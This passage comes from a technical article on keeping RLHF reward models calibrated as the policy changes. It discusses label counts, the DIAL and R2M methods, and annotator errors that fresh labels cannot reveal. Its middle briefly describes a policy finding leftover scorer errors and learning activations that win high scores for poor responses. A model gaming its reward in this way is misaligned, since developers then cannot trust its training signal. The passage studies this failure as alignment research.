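Real errors are rarely this simple. If good and bad responses have the same score, the developer has to retrain the reward model to tell them apart, which takes many more labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do clearly better than chance, although updating an existing model may take fewer.

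The number of labels needed for a calibration check depends on how small an error the developer wants to find. If about 80% of responses are good, the standard error of the observed share is 0.4/√N for N labels. Here is how many labels make an error twice as large as its standard error, with a check for rare harm added:

| What the developer wants to find | Labels |
|---|---|
| An average error of 0.10 | 64 |
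| An average error of 0.05 | 256 |
| An error of 0.05 in each of ten bins | 2,560 |
| 95% confidence that under 0.5% of unflagged responses are harmful | 598, if none is harmful |

With the label counts in the first three rows, a developer would detect the error only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many labels. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough for a simple correction (Li and colleagues used 512 to remove a length bias), but a full reliability diagram takes thousands.

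How often to collect fresh labels depends on how quickly the policy changes. C-GRPO recalibrates every 50 training steps, which is practical because a program checks the answers. A developer who relies on human annotators could instead have them label a batch each time the policy moves by another nat of KL divergence. Ten batches of 128 would take 1,280 labels and would usually detect an average error of 0.10.

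One round of labelling is not enough if training continues, because the policy then optimises against the corrected scorer and can find the errors that remain. Some labels from each batch should also be kept out of retraining and used for testing, because a reward model will look better on labels it has already learned from.

### Following the policy without new labels

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to adapt the reward model using only unlabelled responses from the current policy. Their method, DIAL, trains a second network to distinguish the old labelled responses from the new ones by their embeddings. It also trains the reward model to produce embeddings that this network can't distinguish, while still predicting the old preferences. Ideally, what the reward model learned about the old responses then carries over to the new ones.

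One experiment used DIAL in PPO training on prompts from XSTest, which the policy should either answer or refuse. After each pass through the prompts, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The experiment measured how often the policy chose correctly between answering and refusing, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's probabilities became more accurate.

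Matching the embeddings of old and new responses can also hide real differences between them. Suppose half of the old responses are good, while 80% of the new ones are. If the two sets of embeddings match exactly, some good new responses must have embeddings like those of bad old ones. If the policy has instead developed a new flaw, the reward model might learn to ignore the feature that reveals it. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their method can match the two sets in the wrong way, and recommend more varied unlabelled data.

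*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as an extra input, so the scores can adjust as the policy changes. The paper reports that this method, R2M, performs significantly better with little extra computation.

R2M could help if the policy's activations contain information about quality that the reward model misses in the text. But people judge only the text, and, as with harm probes, an update to the policy could change the score of the same text. The policy might also learn activations that earn a high score for a poor response.

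### When people cannot judge the responses

Fresh labels don't correct mistakes that annotators make consistently. Suppose 40% of a policy's responses are good and the rest contain subtle errors. If annotators approve 95% of the good responses and 70% of the bad ones, they approve 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%, of all responses. A scorer that gives every response 0.80 would look perfectly calibrated even though only 40% are good, and collecting more labels would not reveal the error. An ensemble trained on these labels would not help, because all its members would learn the same mistake.

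Experts can expose the problem if they can judge the responses accurately. In this example, an expert who rechecked 50 approved responses would find that about 26 were bad. The developer could use such checks to correct the estimated share of good responses, but would need to repeat them as the policy changes, because the policy's errors may become harder to notice. A stronger AI judge could replace the expert, but someone would first need reliable labels to test it.

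Wu and Choudhury tested whether labels from easier tasks could substitute for labels on tasks that are too hard to label. They trained a reward model on human ratings of short fragments of student essays, then used it to score whole essays. Its scores correlated with human ratings of the essays at 0.52, and DIAL raised this correlation to 0.58. A reward model trained on labels for whole essays reached 0.86.
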